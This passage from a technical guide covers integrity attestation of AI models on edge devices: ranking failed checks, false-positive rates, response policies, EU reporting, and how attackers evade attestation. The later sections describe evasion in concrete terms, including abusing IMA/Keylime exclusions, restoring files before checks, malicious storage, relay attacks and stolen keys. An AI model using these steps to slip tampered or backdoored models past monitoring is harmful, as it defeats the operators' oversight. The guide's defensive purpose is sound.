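One method is to look for attributes that are more common among failed devices than among the rest. It often uses the risk ratio, which is the failure rate of devices with an attribute divided by the failure rate of devices without it.

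Suppose 120 devices fail in a fleet of 100,000, and 90 of the 120 have a chip revision found in 5,000 devices. The risk ratio is

(90 ÷ 5,000) ÷ (30 ÷ 95,000) = 1.8% ÷ 0.032% ≈ 57.

If the chip revision made no difference, only about six of the 120 failed devices would have it. The calculation also requires data on intact devices. If 75,000 devices had this revision, 90 failures out of 120 would be the expected number, and the risk ratio would be 1.

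Lin, Curelea and colleagues (2019), in *Fast Dimensional Analysis for Root Cause Investigation in a Large-Scale Service Environment*, describe a search of this kind at Facebook. They use three other measures, which have these values for the chip revision:

| Measure | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Share of failed devices that have the attribute | 90 ÷ 120 = 75% |
| Confidence | Share of devices with the attribute that fail | 90 ÷ 5,000 = 1.8% |
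| Lift | Support divided by the attribute's share of the whole fleet | 75% ÷ 5% = 15 |

Lin and colleagues rank causes by lift because a good explanation can have very low confidence when failures are rare, as it does here.

#### Combinations of attributes

Some failures occur only when two conditions are present together, such as version 7 of the model running on one particular chip. Each condition alone may look almost normal, so the search has to include combinations. It starts with single attributes, drops those that appear in too few failures, and combines the rest. Dropping them is safe because a combination can't appear in more failures than any one of its attributes does.

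At Facebook, some servers did not come back online after a restart. Experts needed hours to trace the problem to a combination of firmware version, component model and server model. Lin and colleagues later ran their method on the same data and found this combination in two seconds.

#### Coincidences

Lin and colleagues' server data had about 20 attributes with some 1,500 different values. If an operator tests all 1,500 values and accepts a 5% risk of a false finding each time, it will get about 75 false findings even if none of the values matters. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted risk by the number of tests, so each finding would need a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 1,500, or about 0.003%. The chip revision easily meets this threshold, but weaker causes may not.

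Small groups are especially unreliable. If a fleet has five regions of equal size and five devices fail at random, at least three of them will be in the same region 29% of the time.

#### Correlated attributes

An attribute can also have a high risk ratio just because it often occurs together with the real cause. Suppose 4,000 of the 5,000 devices with the new chip revision are in the north:

| Group | Devices | Failures | Failure rate |
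|---|---|---|---|
| North, new chip revision | 4,000 | 72 | 1.8% |
| North, other chips | 16,000 | 5 | 0.03% |
| Elsewhere, new chip revision | 1,000 | 18 | 1.8% |
| Elsewhere, other chips | 79,000 | 25 | 0.03% |

Devices with the same chip fail equally often in the north and elsewhere. The north's overall risk ratio of about 7 therefore comes from its mix of chips and isn't evidence of a regional attack.

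Castelluccio, Sansone and colleagues (2017), in *Automatically Analyzing Groups of Crashes for Finding Correlations*, describe a misleading correlation in Firefox crash reports. One system file appeared in 83.9% of the reports in a group, compared with 33.91% of all reports. The difference nearly disappeared among Windows 10 reports, where the figures were 100% and 98.44%, because the file was part of Windows 10.

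This comparison is impossible if two attributes always occur together. In the Facebook case, a combination of storage interface, component model and CPU model fitted the failed restarts as well as the combination the experts had found, so an engineer had to decide which was right.

### Nazar: finding out why models lose accuracy

Hao, Karayanni and colleagues (2023), in *Nazar*, applied attribute search to AI models on mobile devices. Their system looks for the causes of drift, here meaning input that differs from the training data, such as photographs taken in snow. It works as follows:

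1. After each inference, the device marks the input as drift if the model's highest probability is below 0.9.
2. It sends the mark to a server with the time, its location and other details. The server adds the weather.
3. The server searches for combinations of up to three attributes that are linked to drift, and ranks them by risk ratio.
4. It removes redundant combinations. If "snow" ranks higher than "snow in New York", it keeps only "snow".
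5. It relabels all the inputs that the top cause explains as normal, and checks whether the next cause still stands out.
6. It adapts a separate version of the model to each remaining cause.

Step 5 would also solve the problem with the northern devices. If the operator relabels the 90 failures on devices with the new chip revision as passes, the north's risk ratio falls from 7 to 0.8.

Hao and colleagues tested Nazar on 27,604 images of traffic objects from European cities and on a larger set of animal photographs. They simulated the devices and added artificial rain, snow and fog on days when historical records showed such weather. In eight tests with known causes, Nazar sorted the images perfectly in seven and scored 0.874 out of 1 in the other. Without steps 4 and 5, it was perfect in only two, and its lowest score was 0.773. The marks from individual devices were much less accurate,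 so combining them helped.

On the traffic images, adapting a separate model to each cause improved average accuracy by 10.1% to 19.4% over adapting one model to everything. Finding the causes took 46 seconds on average, and adapting the models took most of an hour.

None of these tests involved tampering, and an operator would have to change Nazar's settings to use it for failed checks. By default, it ignores any cause with a confidence below 51%. This threshold is reasonable for snow, which affects most of the images taken in it, but it would rule out the chip revision, which has a confidence of 1.8%.

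Nazar can also miss a cause that nobody has recorded. Hao and colleagues give the example of poor lenses from one manufacturer. If the data do not include the lens maker, the system may attribute the failures to the phone model or the location instead. An operator that does not record who supplied its memory chips could make the same mistake.

### Clustering similar failures

Clustering compares the failure records with each other, so it does not need data on intact devices. It requires a measure of how different two records are. A simple one is the share of fields that differ:

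| Record | Component | Digest | Chip revision | Version | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Model | 7c1e… | C | 7 | North |
| B | Model | 7c1e… | C | 7 | South |
| C | Model | 04ba… | A | 6 | North |

Records A and B differ in one field out of five, so their distance is 0.2. The distance is 0.6 between A and C, and 0.8 between B and C. If the operator groups records with a distance of at most 0.3, A and B form a cluster and C stays alone.

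The result depends on choices the operator has to make. The grouping method should probably give the digest more weight than the region, because two devices rarely have the same wrong digest by chance. It can check whether digests are equal, but not how similar the files are. Hao and colleagues decided against clustering because many algorithms need the number of clusters in advance and can be slow on large datasets.

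Clustering also does not show whether a shared attribute is unusual. If 80% of the fleet is in the north, most clusters will contain mainly northern devices. An operator can therefore cluster the failures first and then search each cluster for attributes that are more common there than in the whole fleet.

#### Crash reports from a billion computers

Microsoft has grouped failures on a far larger scale. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* reviews ten years of Windows Error Reporting, which runs on about a billion computers. About 60 servers can process well over 100 million reports a day. When a program crashes, the computer labels the crash with the program, the module and the position in the code. The servers then refine the groups with more than 500 rules.

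Most reports contain only the label, and the server adds one to that group's count. If programmers need more information, the system requests memory contents with later reports. An operator could similarly transfer less data by retrieving the model file from only two or three devices in each cluster. Fetching a 4 GB model from 88 devices would transfer 352 GB.

The system has found bad software, faulty hardware and malware:

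- In one group of crashes, 96% of the computers had the same third-party driver, far more than its market share. The vendor found a bug in it.
- In 2007, many crash reports came from computers with one type of processor. The manufacturer knew about the fault but not how often it occurred. Two days after it released a fix, reports had fallen to 20% of their peak.
- Also in 2007, the Renos malware made the Windows desktop crash repeatedly, causing almost 1.2 million reports a day.

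Relatively few computers sent the Renos reports, and one of them sent 27,000. An operator should therefore count failed devices rather than failed checks. Otherwise, one failed camera that reports every hour will be counted as 24 failures a day. Renos was easy to notice because it made computers unusable, which a backdoor in a model would not do.

#### Wrong groups

Even this system often groups reports wrongly. In tests of a preview of Office 2010, up to 37% of reports may have been in the wrong group because the system had split reports of the same bug across several groups. Among Windows kernel crashes in 2008, up to 14% were in the wrong group because it had put reports of different bugs together.

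Splitting is a particular risk for AI models because one model can have many digests. If an attacker alters a model before the operator compiles it for five chip types, the fleet will report five unexpected digests. Each will occur on only one chip type, so the attack may look like five separate hardware problems, though the operator might notice that all five appeared after the same release. Castelluccio and colleagues describe a similar mistake at Mozilla, which develops Firefox. One bug caused crashes in different functions depending on the processor or graphics card, so Mozilla's system put the crashes in separate groups, each of which seemed to have a hardware cause.

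Castelluccio and colleagues checked their search tool on 41 fixed bugs for which developers had used it. The results helped fix 19 bugs, were correct but not useful for another 19, and were misleading for three. The researchers believe better grouping would have prevented two of the three misleading results. The sample may be too favourable, since it includes only bugs where a developer had copied the tool's results into the bug report, and developers may be more likely to copy useful results.

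### From a cluster to a cause

Suppose that 88 of the 90 failures with the new chip revision have the same unexpected digest, and the other 30 failures in the fleet all have different digests.

Random faults would almost never produce the same digest 88 times, so these devices very probably have the same file. Either the operator made a special build for this chip revision and forgot to register it, or an attacker copied one altered model to many devices. The other two failures with this chip revision are probably unrelated, because 5,000 devices would have 1.6 failures on average at the other chips' failure rate.

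The operator can distinguish between a forgotten build and an attack as follows:

1. It searches the release log for the digest. If the digest is there, it rebuilds the file from the approved model on a separate computer and compares the hashes. The log alone is not enough, because an attacker who controls the build server could have added the entry.
2. If the digest is not in the log, it retrieves the file from two or three devices and hashes it. Malware could send the approved file instead, but its hash would not match the digest that the device reported.
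3. It compares the retrieved file with the approved model. An extra branch or unexplained changes to the weights suggest tampering.

The 30 different digests are consistent with storage or memory faults. The operator can ask each device to read and hash the file again. If the digest is now correct, the cause was probably a temporary error. If not, the operator can compare the file with the approved one to see what has changed. Different digests do not rule out an attack, though, because an attacker could add a few random bytes to each copy of an altered model.

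The same approach works for other patterns:

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Same unexpected digest, soon after an update | Unlisted build, or an attack on the build server | Release log and an independent rebuild |
| Same unexpected digest, no recent update | One altered model copied to many devices | Retrieved copy of the file |
| Different digests across the fleet | Storage or memory faults | Second reading, then comparison with the approved file |
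| Different digests, mostly in one hardware batch | Defective memory or storage chips | Hardware test of several devices |
| Digest of an older approved version | Failed update or rollback attack | Update history and version counter |
| Several components fail at one site | Local attacker or power problem | Inspection of the site |
| One device with a digest seen nowhere else | Fault or targeted attack | Retrieved copy, then inspection of the device |

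A cluster of failures only suggests a cause, and the attribute the failures share may be only indirectly related to it. One Firefox crash was more common among people without an ad blocker. Castelluccio and colleagues think a particular advertisement caused it, but the crash disappeared before anyone could confirm this.

An attack on a single device does not form a cluster. If a burglar alters only the camera at the back door of one warehouse, the operator sees 31 different digests instead of 30. Ranking failures by cluster size would put this camera last, even though one altered camera is enough for a burglary. That ranking makes sense for ordinary bugs, and Microsoft's *How many failure reports does a bug have to get before Windows will fix it?* (2010) describes each crash report as in effect a vote for fixing the problem.

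Putting the rarest failures first is not a reliable alternative. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) found that ranking by rarity put harmless alerts above real attacks in two sets of security data, because the attacks caused short bursts of identical alerts. The operator should instead rank single failures by what the device protects, for example by examining a camera at the back door before one that counts lorries.

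## False positives and what to do about a failed check

Most of the failed checks an operator has to rank will be false positives, meaning alarms on devices that nobody has tampered with. This is true even when the checks are accurate, because tampering is rare.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose that attackers have tampered with 100 devices in a fleet of 1,000,000. The checks detect 99% of the tampered devices and raise an alarm on 0.1% of the intact ones:

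- 100 × 0.99 = 99 real alarms
- 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

The operator gets about 1,100 alarms, and only 9% of them are real. In general, the share of real alarms is

p · d ÷ (p · d + (1 − p) · f),

where p is the share of devices with tampering, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Raising d from 99% to 100% would add one real alarm and leave the share at 9%. Lowering f has a much larger effect:

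| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 91% |

The operator can measure the false-positive rate, f, on devices it knows to be intact, but it has to guess the share of devices that have been altered, p. If an attacker has altered one camera rather than 100, the same checks still produce about 1,000 false alarms, and each alarm has about a 0.1% chance of being real.

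A false positive rate also needs a unit of time. Spina and colleagues recommend checking a running system every 60 seconds by default, which is 1,440 checks a day. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, an intact device would have a 76% chance of at least one false alarm each day. To reduce that daily chance to 0.1%, the rate per check would have to be about one in 1.4 million.

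### When a second test helps

Repeating a failed check removes false alarms with a temporary cause, such as a read error that does not recur, but not those with a lasting cause. If the operator forgot to register an update, an intact device with that update fails every time.

Suppose the operator tests all 1,100 devices again. The tampering is still there, so the 99 real alarms remain, and the result depends on what caused the others:

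| Causes of the 1,000 false alarms | False alarms after the second test | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| All passing faults | 1 | 99% |
| 600 passing faults, 400 unlisted updates | About 400 | 20% |
| All unlisted updates | 1,000 | 9% |

The second test has to include a new measurement, because a second quote alone would only sign the same bad register value with a new nonce. If the measurement is taken at start-up, the camera has to restart. Restarting erases whatever was in memory, so the operator should first save the event log and, if possible, a copy of the suspect file.

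A pass on the second test does not prove that the first result was wrong, since an attacker may have restored the approved file in the meantime. The operator should keep the first failure on record and look more closely at a device that alternates between failing and passing.

When a check fails for a lasting reason, a different kind of evidence is more useful than repeating the check. Suppose 60% of tampered devices but only 3% of intact ones are unusually slow for their cohort. Among the 1,100 devices with alarms, about 59 tampered and 30 intact ones would be slow, so 66% of the slow devices would be tampered. The operator should examine these 89 devices first but not dismiss the rest, which include 40 tampered devices.

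### Updates and the Keylime study

Ordinary software updates are a major cause of lasting false alarms. An update changes the state that remote verifiers trust, which produces enough false positives to make monitoring unreliable (Ozga, Le Quoc and Fetzer, 2021, *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system*).

*Towards Continuous Integrity Attestation and Its Challenges in Practice* (Ruffin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a case study of Keylime working with IMA, the Linux tool that hashes files as programs use them. According to a summary by Sasaki and colleagues, unexpected operating-system updates made attestation fail on healthy machines in the study's experiments. The study also identified five vulnerabilities that let attackers avoid detection. Dynamically generated policies mitigate these issues, but the verifier still has to monitor the machines online all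 the time, which is easier for servers than for a sensor that connects once a day.

A policy here is essentially the list of approved hashes and the files to ignore. If a camera installs an update at 2 a.m. and an employee adds the new hashes at 9 a.m., the camera can fail every check for seven hours. Keylime has a tool that builds a policy from a local or remote repository of software packages. To prevent these failures, the operator can copy new packages to its own repository and give the cameras access only after the verifier has the updated policy, in the same order as for a new model. The cameras must not install updates from anywhere else. Waiting for the policy delays security fixes, so the operator should automate the process.

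A list made from packages can still be incomplete, because some packages run scripts that create or change files during installation. Ozga and colleagues handle updates by placing an intermediary between the operating system and the software repositories. Automatic approval is also risky, because if an attacker gets a malicious package into the repository, the tool will add the package's hashes to the list.

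#### How avoiding alarms creates gaps

Operators can also reduce false alarms by excluding files that change often, but an attacker can use those exclusions. In February 2025, Nicholas Wang, a researcher at the University of Illinois, described several gaps of this kind to the developers of IMA. His group found them in experiments with Keylime and IMA in a simulated deployment.

One gap arises because IMA normally records an unchanged file only once between restarts. On the warehouse camera, an attacker could use it as follows:

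1. The operator has told Keylime to ignore a folder of temporary files, because their hashes keep changing.
2. The attacker puts a program in this folder and runs it. IMA records the hash, but Keylime ignores the entry.
3. The attacker moves the program to a system folder on the same file system. IMA treats it as the file it has already recorded and adds no new entry.

The program can then run from a folder that Keylime is supposed to check, without causing an alarm until the camera restarts.

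If a camera ran a vulnerable program before the operator replaced it, the old version's hash is already in the list. Under the same rule, an attacker who starts the old version again before a restart adds no new entry, so the verifier has no sign that it is back in use.

IMA can also miss scripts. When someone passes a script to an interpreter such as Python, IMA may measure only the interpreter. This matters for AI because developers often write preprocessing code in Python. Recent Linux kernels let an interpreter check whether a script may run, and IMA can then measure the script, but each interpreter's developers have to add this check.

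The operator could instead have IMA measure every file that programs read. Wang suspects this would be unmanageable and far too slow. It would also cause more false alarms, since the list would need a hash for each data file. A rule covering only the folders that contain the model and its scripts would be more practical on a camera, which runs the same few programs every day.

Excluding files from measurement reduces the number of alarms, but it can also let an attack go unnoticed. Keylime's *Run-time Integrity Monitoring* includes a demonstration policy that makes IMA skip several file systems. The kernel itself generates the contents of some of these, but the policy also skips tmpfs, which keeps temporary files in memory. A program that an attacker starts from tmpfs would leave no entry in IMA's log. Operators should therefore review each exclusion for whether an attacker could use it to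 avoid detection.

### Faulty hardware

A device can also fail a check because its hardware has changed the model or computed the wrong hash. Processors sometimes give wrong results without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild et al., Google, 2021) reported a few faulty processor cores per several thousand machines. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit et al., Meta, 2021) reported that tests on hundreds of thousands of machines had found hundreds of faulty processors. Both results suggest a rate of very roughly one machine in 1,000.

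At that rate, a fleet of a million devices would contain about 1,000 with a faulty processor, ten times the number of tampered devices in the earlier example. Not all of them would fail attestation, because a fault may affect only instructions that hashing doesn't use. The rate could be quite different on cameras and phones, since both companies tested servers.

A faulty processor core can be consistently wrong. Google's engineers found one that made errors when encrypting data and reversed them when decrypting, so the data looked correct on that core but was gibberish on any other. A core that always makes the same mistake in hashing would fail an intact model every time, so repeating the test on that core would make the failure look like tampering. The device should therefore repeat the hash on a different core, or the operator should retrieve the file and hash it on its own server.

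Memory errors are more common. Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber found in *DRAM Errors in the Wild* (2009) that more than 8% of the memory modules in Google's servers had at least one correctable error a year. The servers had error-correcting memory, so most of these errors did no harm. On a device without error correction, the same fault could change a weight. The figure is old and was not measured on edge devices, which use different memory chips and often run in much hotter places.

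Flash storage, where a camera keeps its model file, wears out with repeated writing and slowly loses charge. Its controller corrects small errors, but eventually there may be too many to correct. If an operator rarely rewrites the model file, charge loss over several years is a greater risk than wear.

An alarm from faulty hardware is a false positive only in the sense that nobody attacked the device. If the weights have changed, the camera may be missing intruders, and the operator has to repair it whatever the cause.

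### When the owner disagrees with the policy

A check can fail without an attack or an error. For example, if an owner installs an alternative operating system on a phone, the phone correctly reports that it is not running the manufacturer's system. The owner authorised the change, but Google, the manufacturer and the operator did not. Whether this counts as tampering depends on whose authorisation is necessary, which more accurate measurements cannot settle.

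Google argues that a server needs a simple way to recognise a phone whose software has passed known tests. Play Integrity's "device" label does this by excluding phones with unlocked bootloaders or uncertified systems. If the bootloader is unlocked, someone with access to the phone can install an altered system that disables an app's safety filter or reads its model from memory. Most operators cannot judge for themselves whether an unfamiliar version of Android is safe.

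GrapheneOS, a version of Android with extra security features, is the most difficult case for this policy. Users can relock the bootloader after installing it, and the phone then verifies the system with the GrapheneOS key at each start. The project objects that Play Integrity does not give GrapheneOS phones its stronger labels but accepts phones with serious gaps in their security updates. Google's definitions partly support this complaint, because a manufacturer's phone that is years out of date can get the "device" label, while an up-to-date phone with GrapheneOS cannot.

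LineageOS has a weaker technical case. Volunteers maintain this version of Android for many phones, including some whose manufacturers no longer provide updates. Installing it may give an owner newer security fixes and make the phone safer against remote malware. But on most of these phones the bootloader has to stay unlocked, so the phone cannot reliably stop an altered system from starting and may be less safe against someone with physical access.

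Critics also object that certification gives Google control over its competitors. An alternative system can be secure and still fail because its developer has no commercial agreement with Google. Even a perfectly accurate verdict would not resolve this objection, because it concerns competition.

An operator can set its own policy instead of adopting Google's by using Android key attestation. Its verifier can then accept the GrapheneOS key and also require a locked bootloader and recent patches. For an app that needs protection from malware, this is a better rule than rejecting every alternative operating system, though the operator has to keep up with GrapheneOS's keys and releases.

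The verifier should also report these phones separately from phones with an unknown system. Otherwise, if 2,000 owners have installed an alternative system, their alarms would hide 99 real ones, and the message "your phone is compromised" would be false for those owners.

### PASS, ALERT and FAIL

Spina and colleagues offer a set of rules for turning evidence into action. Their MITRE draft gives a verdict for each layer of the system:

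| Layer | Example of a mismatch | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Firmware below the minimum version | PASS, FAIL |
| Image | Unlisted operating system or model file | PASS, FAIL |
| Runtime: kernel | Altered table of system calls | PASS, ALERT, FAIL |
| Runtime: applications | Connection to an unexpected server | PASS, ALERT, FAIL |

A FAIL in any layer makes the overall verdict FAIL, and the system withdraws trust from the machine. If there is no FAIL but at least one ALERT, the machine keeps its permissions and the operator receives an alert. Unchecked layers do not affect the verdict, so the results must list which layers were active. Otherwise, a PASS from two layers would look the same as a PASS from four.

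The operator cannot change how the verdicts combine, but it can help decide what counts as a mismatch. For example, it sets the profile of expected behaviour for its own applications and can begin in a learning mode, where unusual behaviour causes only an ALERT. The operator then has time to correct the profile before a false alarm can interrupt the service.

The image layer has no such mode. Any mismatch there is a FAIL, and trust is withdrawn immediately, even though an unlisted update is one of the most likely causes of a false positive. This strictness is reasonable for the virtual machines that the draft mainly concerns, because an operator can often replace one from a clean image within minutes, but a device such as a camera on a warehouse wall is much harder to replace.

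The ALERT verdict can also be stricter than it looks. The draft lets operators connect attestation to a system that issues short-lived credentials, and suggests issuing and renewing these only for machines with a PASS. A machine on ALERT would then keep its current permissions only until its credentials expired.

### Choosing a response

Withdrawing trust need not mean switching the device off. Keylime's *Attestation Security* lists several uses for a verdict, including sending an alert, deciding whether to accept a program's identity, and releasing the key to encrypted data. An operator can arrange its responses by how much damage each does if the alarm is false:

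| Response | When it is suitable | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Recheck | Almost any failure | A short delay, or a restart |
| Alert a person | The cause is unclear or affects many devices | Staff time |
| Restore the model | Only the model file has changed | One download and a short interruption |
| Withhold keys | Secrets would be at risk | No access to protected data or models |
| Isolate the device | It could harm other systems | Loss of the service |

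The choice depends on the chance q that the alarm is real. Isolation is worthwhile if

q · L > (1 − q) · C,

where L is the loss that isolation would prevent on a tampered device and C is the cost of isolating an intact one. When 9% of alarms are real, L has to be about ten times C. A recheck costs so little that it is nearly always worthwhile, while isolating the only camera at a back door could help a burglar.

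Restoring the model works only if the firmware and operating system are sound, so the operator should check them first. The operator should also keep the bad file for analysis and require a new attestation after the restore. If the restored file also becomes corrupted, the storage chip may be failing or malware may still be present.

Withholding keys does not immediately stop a device from using a key it already holds. A camera that decrypted its model at start-up can keep running it until it restarts. Withholding keys protects future data and new versions of the model, so it works best with keys that expire quickly. Isolation can stop a device from sending anything, but the operator should leave one restricted connection open so that the device can be repaired without sending a technician.

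These responses can be very fast. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) describes a test on rented servers that involved running a script that was not on Keylime's list of approved files. Keylime detected it in under a second, and the whole process of cutting the server's encrypted connections to the others took about three seconds. A fast response limits what an attacker can do, but after a faulty release it could also disconnect thousands of intact devices before anyone had read the first alert.

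An operator can reduce this risk by limiting how many devices the system may isolate automatically in an hour. An attacker might try to exploit the limit by making many devices fail at once, so the system should not treat the other failing devices as healthy once it reaches the limit. It can withhold their keys, which is easier to reverse than isolation, and alert a person to decide what else to do.

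#### Devices that cannot just stop

Shutting down some devices can be dangerous. If a car's driver-assistance model fails a check on a motorway, shutting down the computer at once could cause the accident that the check is meant to prevent. The car should instead warn the driver and hand over control or, if the driver does not respond, slow down and stop in a safe place. A check before the journey can be stricter, because leaving the assistance off in a parked car is harmless.

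A medical device needs a similar plan. Suppose an AI model that adjusts the dose from an infusion pump fails its check. Continuing to follow the model might be fatal, but so might stopping the drug. The pump could instead ignore the model, continue at a rate that a doctor has set, within fixed limits, and alert the staff.

The fallback must not depend on the component that failed. A simple program with its own measured code and fixed limits is better than an older version of the same model, which an attacker may also have altered. The fallback must also be safe to run for more than a few minutes, because an attacker who can corrupt one byte of the model can trigger it deliberately.

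The MITRE draft also applies to factories, where it covers gateways between office and control networks, as well as edge controllers that supervise machinery. If a gateway loses its permissions after a failed check, the machines behind it need to continue safely without it. Operators should test this before they let a verifier block traffic automatically.

### Reporting to the authorities

If an alarm turns out to be real, the manufacturer may have a legal duty to report it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most connected hardware and software sold in the EU. Its reporting duties, set out in Article 14, are due to apply from 11 September 2026, including to products already on the market. Most of the Act's other requirements do not start until December 2027.

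The manufacturer has to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe incidents that affect the security of the product. It sends the reports through a single platform to the responsible national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency:

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
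| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | Within one month after the fuller notification |

It also has to inform the affected users. An operator that only buys cameras does not have these duties under the Act, but one that sells its own cameras or app may be the manufacturer.

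A failed check alone does not require a report. The Act counts a vulnerability as actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. An unregistered update or an owner installing GrapheneOS does not meet this definition. An attack on a build server that puts a backdoored model into an update could be a severe incident, because it can introduce malicious code into the product.

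The Act doesn't cover medical devices and motor vehicles that fall under EU rules specific to those products, so their manufacturers have to follow their sector's reporting rules.

The 24 hours begin when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation or incident, which may be well after the first alarm. Because only 99 of the 1,100 alarms are real, the manufacturer needs a quick way to confirm an attack. It should record the time of each failure, the result of each recheck and the time someone concluded that the attack was real, since an authority may later ask why a report arrived when it did.

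## How attackers evade the checks

A false negative, in which a tampered device passes its checks, gives the operator no reason to investigate, whereas a false positive at least gets someone's attention. Attackers cause false negatives by breaking an assumption behind a check, for instance that the model stays the same after the device has measured it. The operator can make most of these assumptions harder to break, but doing so always involves some tradeoff.

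### Timing: the device changes around the check

A measurement records a component's state when it is checked, but the device relies on that component at other times. Engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. An attacker can alter the component after a measurement, or alter it earlier and restore the approved version before the next measurement.

*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Rattanavipanon and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of sensors that record a city's electricity use. Malware falsifies the readings for weeks, then restores the approved program just before the check. Checking at random times doesn't solve this, because the malware can monitor the connection that carries the verifier's request.

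A sensor that measures itself on a secret schedule needs no request, but malware can still come and go between two measurements. Closing that gap completely is very expensive. Suppose malware needs a million processor cycles to infect a sensor, do its work and erase itself, which is an eighth of a second at 8 MHz. To catch it every time, the sensor must never run its normal program for longer than that without a new measurement. Measuring 4 KB of memory takes 3.6 million cycles, so the share of time left for normal work is at most

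1 ÷ (1 + 3.6) ≈ 22%.

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues point out that some attacks, such as switching one output on or off, probably need far fewer cycles, which would leave even less.

Their alternative, RATA, adds a small circuit to the chip that detects every write to program memory and records the time of the last one where software cannot change it. The device's measurement covers this record, so malware cannot hide a change by restoring the approved program. Small devices usually lack a reliable clock, as *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) confirms, so a second version stores the verifier's nonce instead of the time. For example, the verifier might send nonce A on Monday, B on Tuesday and C on Wednesday. If the record still contains A on Tuesday, program memory has not changed since Monday's check. If it contains C on Wednesday,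 program memory changed after Tuesday's check, even if the program's hash is correct.

RATA adds no delay and usually saves time, because a device with an unchanged record does not have to hash its whole memory again. However, an operator cannot add the circuit to chips already in service. Every restart also updates the record, so a sensor that often loses power would cause false alarms. The record covers only program memory, so it would protect a model compiled into the firmware but not weights in data memory.

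Larger devices can measure the running kernel repeatedly. Thomas and colleagues do this with a tool that rechecks the kernel's main data structures and control flow. They argue that an attacker who gets in through an unknown flaw still has to make a lasting change to keep control, and that there are relatively few places to make one. Their whole attestation system slows the machine by about 1.3%. Its scope excludes some difficult attacks that exploit two shortcomings of standard Linux mechanisms.

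#### Storage that changes its answer

A device may also read the same file twice and get different data. If memory runs short, Linux discards parts of a file that IMA has already hashed and later reads them from storage again without a new hash. *Subverting Linux' Integrity Measurement Architecture* (Bohling, Mueller and colleagues, 2020) showed that a malicious storage device can return the approved data first and altered data later, so that IMA reports the approved file's hash while the machine uses the altered data.

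They tested the attack on a simulated computer with 512 MiB of memory. Its success depended on how much of the program Linux had to read again:

| Program | Conditions | Share altered |
|---|---|---|
| 64 MiB | Another program uses 1 MiB | 0% |
| 64 MiB | Another program uses 256 MiB | 64% |
| 768 MiB | Program is larger than memory | Over 99% |
| 1 MiB | Second start, after Linux has dropped it from memory | All of the targeted data |

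The attacker has to supply the storage device or replace its firmware, so the risk comes mainly from suppliers, repairers and thieves. A language model of several gigabytes is a more likely target than a small detection model in a camera, because the larger model is less likely to stay in memory.

The countermeasures are fs-verity, which rechecks each block when the system rereads it, and authenticated disk encryption, which works because the storage device does not have the key. Both add work to every read from storage.

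### Identity: the evidence comes from another device

Suppose a phone's owner has disabled an assistant's safety filter but still wants to use the operator's server. In a relay attack, the altered phone could forward the server's nonce to an unaltered phone and return that phone's signed answer. The signature, nonce and measurements are all genuine, but the measurements describe the wrong phone. In 2008, the security researcher Bryan Parno named one form of this attack the cuckoo attack.

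A simple defence for the operator of the warehouse cameras is to keep a list of each camera's attestation key. If a response from camera 17 carries camera 18's signature, the verifier rejects it. The operator must update the list when cameras are replaced. The defence is weaker for an app on private phones, because the operator often accepts any genuine phone and, for privacy, may not want to identify individual phones.

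Binding the evidence to the connection works for phones too. The attested software creates a key pair for the encrypted connection and includes a hash of the public key in its evidence. The server accepts data only over a connection that uses this key. If an altered phone relays an unaltered phone's evidence, the encrypted connection ends in the unaltered phone, and the altered one can only pass on messages it cannot read. This requires the attested software to keep the connection key secret and handle all the data itself. If it sends any image that another program gives it, the attacker can still deliver false images through it.

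#### Distance and timing limits

A relay takes time, so the verifier could reject slow answers. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so each extra millisecond in a round trip could hide a device up to 150 km farther away. Signing evidence can take hundreds of milliseconds, and ordinary variation in that time would probably hide a relay across a city.

Distance limits work only if the device can answer a very short challenge almost instantly. To confirm that a device is within 10 metres, the verifier has to detect an extra delay of about 67 nanoseconds. This requires special radio hardware in the device and a nearby verifier, such as a gateway in the same warehouse, so it is impractical for a server on the internet.

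#### Leaked keys

An attacker who has a copy of the attestation key doesn't need a second device. Malware can sometimes copy the key without anyone opening the device. *A TOCTOU Attack on DICE Attestation* (Hristozov, Wettermann and Huber, 2022) showed that if application firmware on a DICE microcontroller can read the attestation key, malware can save a copy and keep using it after a restart. The paper's countermeasures include verified boot, firmware updates and additional inputs when the chip derives the key. Changing the key makes the stolen copy useless, but the verifier then has to register a new key for every device.

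The verifier cannot recognise a stolen key from the signature. It can look for signs of copying, such as the same key being used in two countries within a minute, and then revoke the key. If each device has its own key, revocation affects only one device. But a manufacturer may install the same key in 100,000 phones so that nobody can use it to track an individual owner. If the key leaks from one phone, revoking it also locks out the other 99,999, but leaving it valid lets the attacker imitate any number of phones.

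Giving each phone its own key and a short-lived certificate avoids this choice. A stolen key stops working when its certificate expires unless the attacker can renew the certificate, and the manufacturer can refuse renewal for that key alone. However, each phone has to go online regularly to renew its certificate.

### Coverage: the device never measured the altered part

Attackers can avoid measurement by altering preprocessing code that the evidence does not cover, or by using files that the operator has excluded, as in the Keylime study. Measuring more files helps but causes more false alarms after updates.

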